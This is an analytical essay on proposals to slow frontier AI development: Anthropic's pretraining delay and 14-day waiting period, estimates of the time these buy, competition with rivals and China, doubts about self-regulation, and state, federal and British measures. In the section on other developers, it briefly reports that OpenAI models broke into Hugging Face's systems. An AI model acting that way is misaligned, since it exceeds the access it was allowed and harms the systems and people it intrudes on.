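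Lifland (2026) prefers the cap for now in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's response. Amodei's route requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the science for doing so is weak. The group's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a related rule, under which outside assessors would hold each company below a maximum level of risk. The group thinks this is probably the ideal system eventually, but that it needs more preparation and may be hard to run competently. Its example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per month. A company exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), so even a small error in the assessors' estimates would matter a great deal. Computing power is easier to measure, though inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

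Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or a company's internal use of it, through a defined procedure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that complied with every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

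### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic announced two new measures on the same day. It had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

News reports sometimes confused the first measure, which delays the pretraining of a model that doesn't exist yet, with two others that apply to finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

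Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026), the extra time helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

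Amodei presented the delay as a large sacrifice, arguing that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that the stock market punishes any company that slows down.

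### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated how far each measure would postpone more dangerous AI, using a model that projects when AI will reach certain milestones with and without a given policy. The published figures are medians of very wide ranges. In the model, a six-week delay to the pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

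The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the training run will benefit from that work when it starts. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given its researchers.

A much simpler calculation than the group's shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose the new model will make research *s* times as fast as it is with the old one. If the model arrives *D* days late, research continues at the old speed in the meantime, and the setback is

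*D* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. The same formula applies to a waiting period, which also leaves researchers with the old model for longer. The last column below assumes that the 14-day wait applies to six successive models.

| How much faster research goes with each new model | Setback from one six-week delay | Setback from six 14-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 25% | 8 days | 17 days |
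| 100% | 21 days | 42 days |

Stopping all research for six weeks would set it back 42 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a two-to-three-day setback corresponds to a new model that makes research 5–8% faster.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies repeatedly, and because later models would probably speed up research more than the next one will. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the group expects that AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it expects the first to arrive about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. Amodei recommended the longer wait for everyone but adopted the shorter one for his own company.

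These estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, assumptions the group itself acknowledges are generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could release ten modest upgrades in a row and argue that none was significant.

Even on the generous assumption, the longer wait would gain much less than the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the danger. If the time gained grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year before the later milestone would require waiting about seven months after every model. So either the waiting period has to become much longer, or most of the slowdown has to come from the fifth principle.

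### Why rivals limit the gain

One company's pause may delay the first dangerous system by even less than it delays the company, because a rival may get there first. Suppose Anthropic is on course to build that system and its nearest rival is three weeks behind. If Anthropic stops all its research for six weeks, the rival builds it first, and the world gains three weeks. The gain is the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, the gain is zero. If every developer stops for six weeks, the world gains six weeks.

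Because the race is so close, a lone delay hurts the company and does little for everyone else. Anthropic made the same argument against pausing alone in June. But the delay could still have benefits that an estimate of dates doesn't capture. Weights that are harder to steal protect people no matter who builds the first dangerous system, and so does a better-aligned Claude, at least where Claude is the system in use.

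If all American companies slowed together, China would be the remaining rival. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could make up the lost ground, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the country's chips equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a fully pooled Chinese project. The advantage also depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China.

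In his response, Lifland doubts that any national lead would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that very low risk would therefore require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The group wants a pause before any deal, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

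This disagreement matters more than the one over 14 days. If one year of alignment research is enough, pacing within the United States might provide it. If ten years are needed, even a perfectly enforced American law would not provide enough time unless China also agreed.

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argued that the driver should stop. After the November essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a closer comparison than 50. Based on the AI Futures Project's figures, this is roughly fair to Anthropic's own commitments, but less fair to the law Amodei proposed, which would let the government order a full stop.

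### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But Karpf argues that the head of a company can't be trusted to restrain it when restraint conflicts with its business, and notes that Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's stock market debut despite his worries.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can work without government enforcement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks obey those supervisors because the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and depended on its fees. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, would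 examine the same models as the Anthropic employees at the next desk and might soon apply to join them. If Anthropic's backers paid a matching salary instead, the evaluator would depend on the people being evaluated.

METR's investigation of Anthropic had useful early results. It produced the evidence of faster progress that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast, and critics of Anthropic have relied on METR's report ever since. But METR could only report its findings and had no power to slow development. Karpf quotes another writer's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

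Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, where he calls for evaluators that companies could not refuse and a government able to block models. But until a legislature passes such a law, Anthropic can withdraw any of its promises.

In February 2026, according to Dawn, Anthropic weakened a pledge to withhold AI that might be dangerous. The pledge no longer applies when a competitor has almost caught up. In November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory, Nolan reports. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers cited the February decision. The statement also accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. On the day trading began,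 more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on building self-improving AI.

The February change follows from Anthropic's own reasoning about pausing alone. If stopping only lets a less careful developer take the lead, it is a mistake to promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. But every developer in a close race can make this argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. The same argument could be used against the 14-day wait, which will really test Anthropic's intentions only when a rival is about to overtake it.

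Some critics also suspect that the warnings are good for business. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a slowdown in June, TechCentral.ie reported, people in the industry and the White House saw an attempt to slow rivals on the pretext of safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models with published weights reduce their commercial advantage. The suspicion fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. A rich company could afford mandatory audits more easily than a newcomer could. But a waiting period would mainly delay whoever has the most capable model, and Karpf himself thought that Anthropic was winning the race.

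### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's presence at the frontier with what he calls a race to the top. He says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and using competition to spread it, not building safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

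He admits that a leading company can do more to pull others upward but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, because the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the recruiting story plausible but doesn't think it justifies the strategy, because competition from Anthropic makes other companies race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers even today's best practices woefully inadequate. He also points to a footnote where Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. How much it would keep is an empirical question, and Amodei's evidence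 is his own impressions of job candidates.

The same mechanism could in principle spread the waiting period. If a rival adopted a wait of 14 or 30 days, Anthropic would lose nothing, and Anthropic's experiment would become much more useful. But a safety practice that slows a company down is harder to spread than one that only costs money, because each company gains if the others adopt it first.

### What other developers said and did

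Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, records that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with the September essay by the night it was published, and lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, describes Hassabis as more cautious than the others and says the White House pushed back.

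This kind of agreement is easy to give, and Musk had signed the 2023 letter too. OpenAI's position also let it decide when to slow down. In a statement on an open letter about pacing from employees of the leading laboratories, the company said only that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

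OpenAI's actions are better evidence. In August it stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's later delay was longer. Both companies had also slowed some releases or sent models first to selected partners. Axios, reporting on Anthropic's September pause, pointed out that neither company was stopping.

These episodes show that a developer can halt part of its work for a few weeks without losing its competitive position, which counts against the claim that competition leaves companies no room to slow down. They don't show that companies would accept a year-long delay. The August and September pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, when a company has its own reasons to stop and fix things. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay, which would make that delay the better precedent.

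### What governments added

The US government had already shown that it could interrupt a company's plans. By Parekh's account, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for one customer at a time. Both actions slowed diffusion, but neither stopped the companies from using the same models in their own research, which is what Amodei's speed limit addresses.

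Since September, governments have mostly added promises and reporting duties.

| Measure | Main content | Pace or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards | Neither directly, since companies mainly check themselves |
| US–China hotline | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Disclosure between governments |
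| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure, with outside checks |
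| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | International principles on human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Mainly disclosure so far |

Six companies signed the White House Accord on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Even binding commitments would regulate how carefully companies work without limiting how fast they go.

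In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps to set up the hotline. It would not slow either country, but it could help with a later agreement, because a government is more likely to accept limits on its own developers if it hears about the other side's accidents.

Nothing suggests that the president wants such limits. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). House Democrats have promised to make AI rules a priority in the new Congress. A bill that set a speed limit would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

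The state laws are binding, but they regulate what companies must tell the public. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the terms for California and New York, including New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is small next to the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public. Each company writes its own safety framework and can change it, so a requirement to publish it would have revealed the February decision but not prevented it. Illinois also requires independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state to do so. The audits start in 2028, which would be after AI has taken over AI research if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

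Britain's plan concerns control more directly. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek this agreement. The principle could limit the pace of AI development if countries took it to forbid full recursive self-improvement. They would then have to define such self-improvement and inspect one another's laboratories.

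Two American proposals come closer to Amodei's fourth and fifth principles. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled plans in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for AI rules and treat recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. California may be more likely to act soon, because it doesn't need the president's agreement and Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco. An emergency shutdown power still differs from a speed limit, since officials would use it only after they had recognized an emergency.
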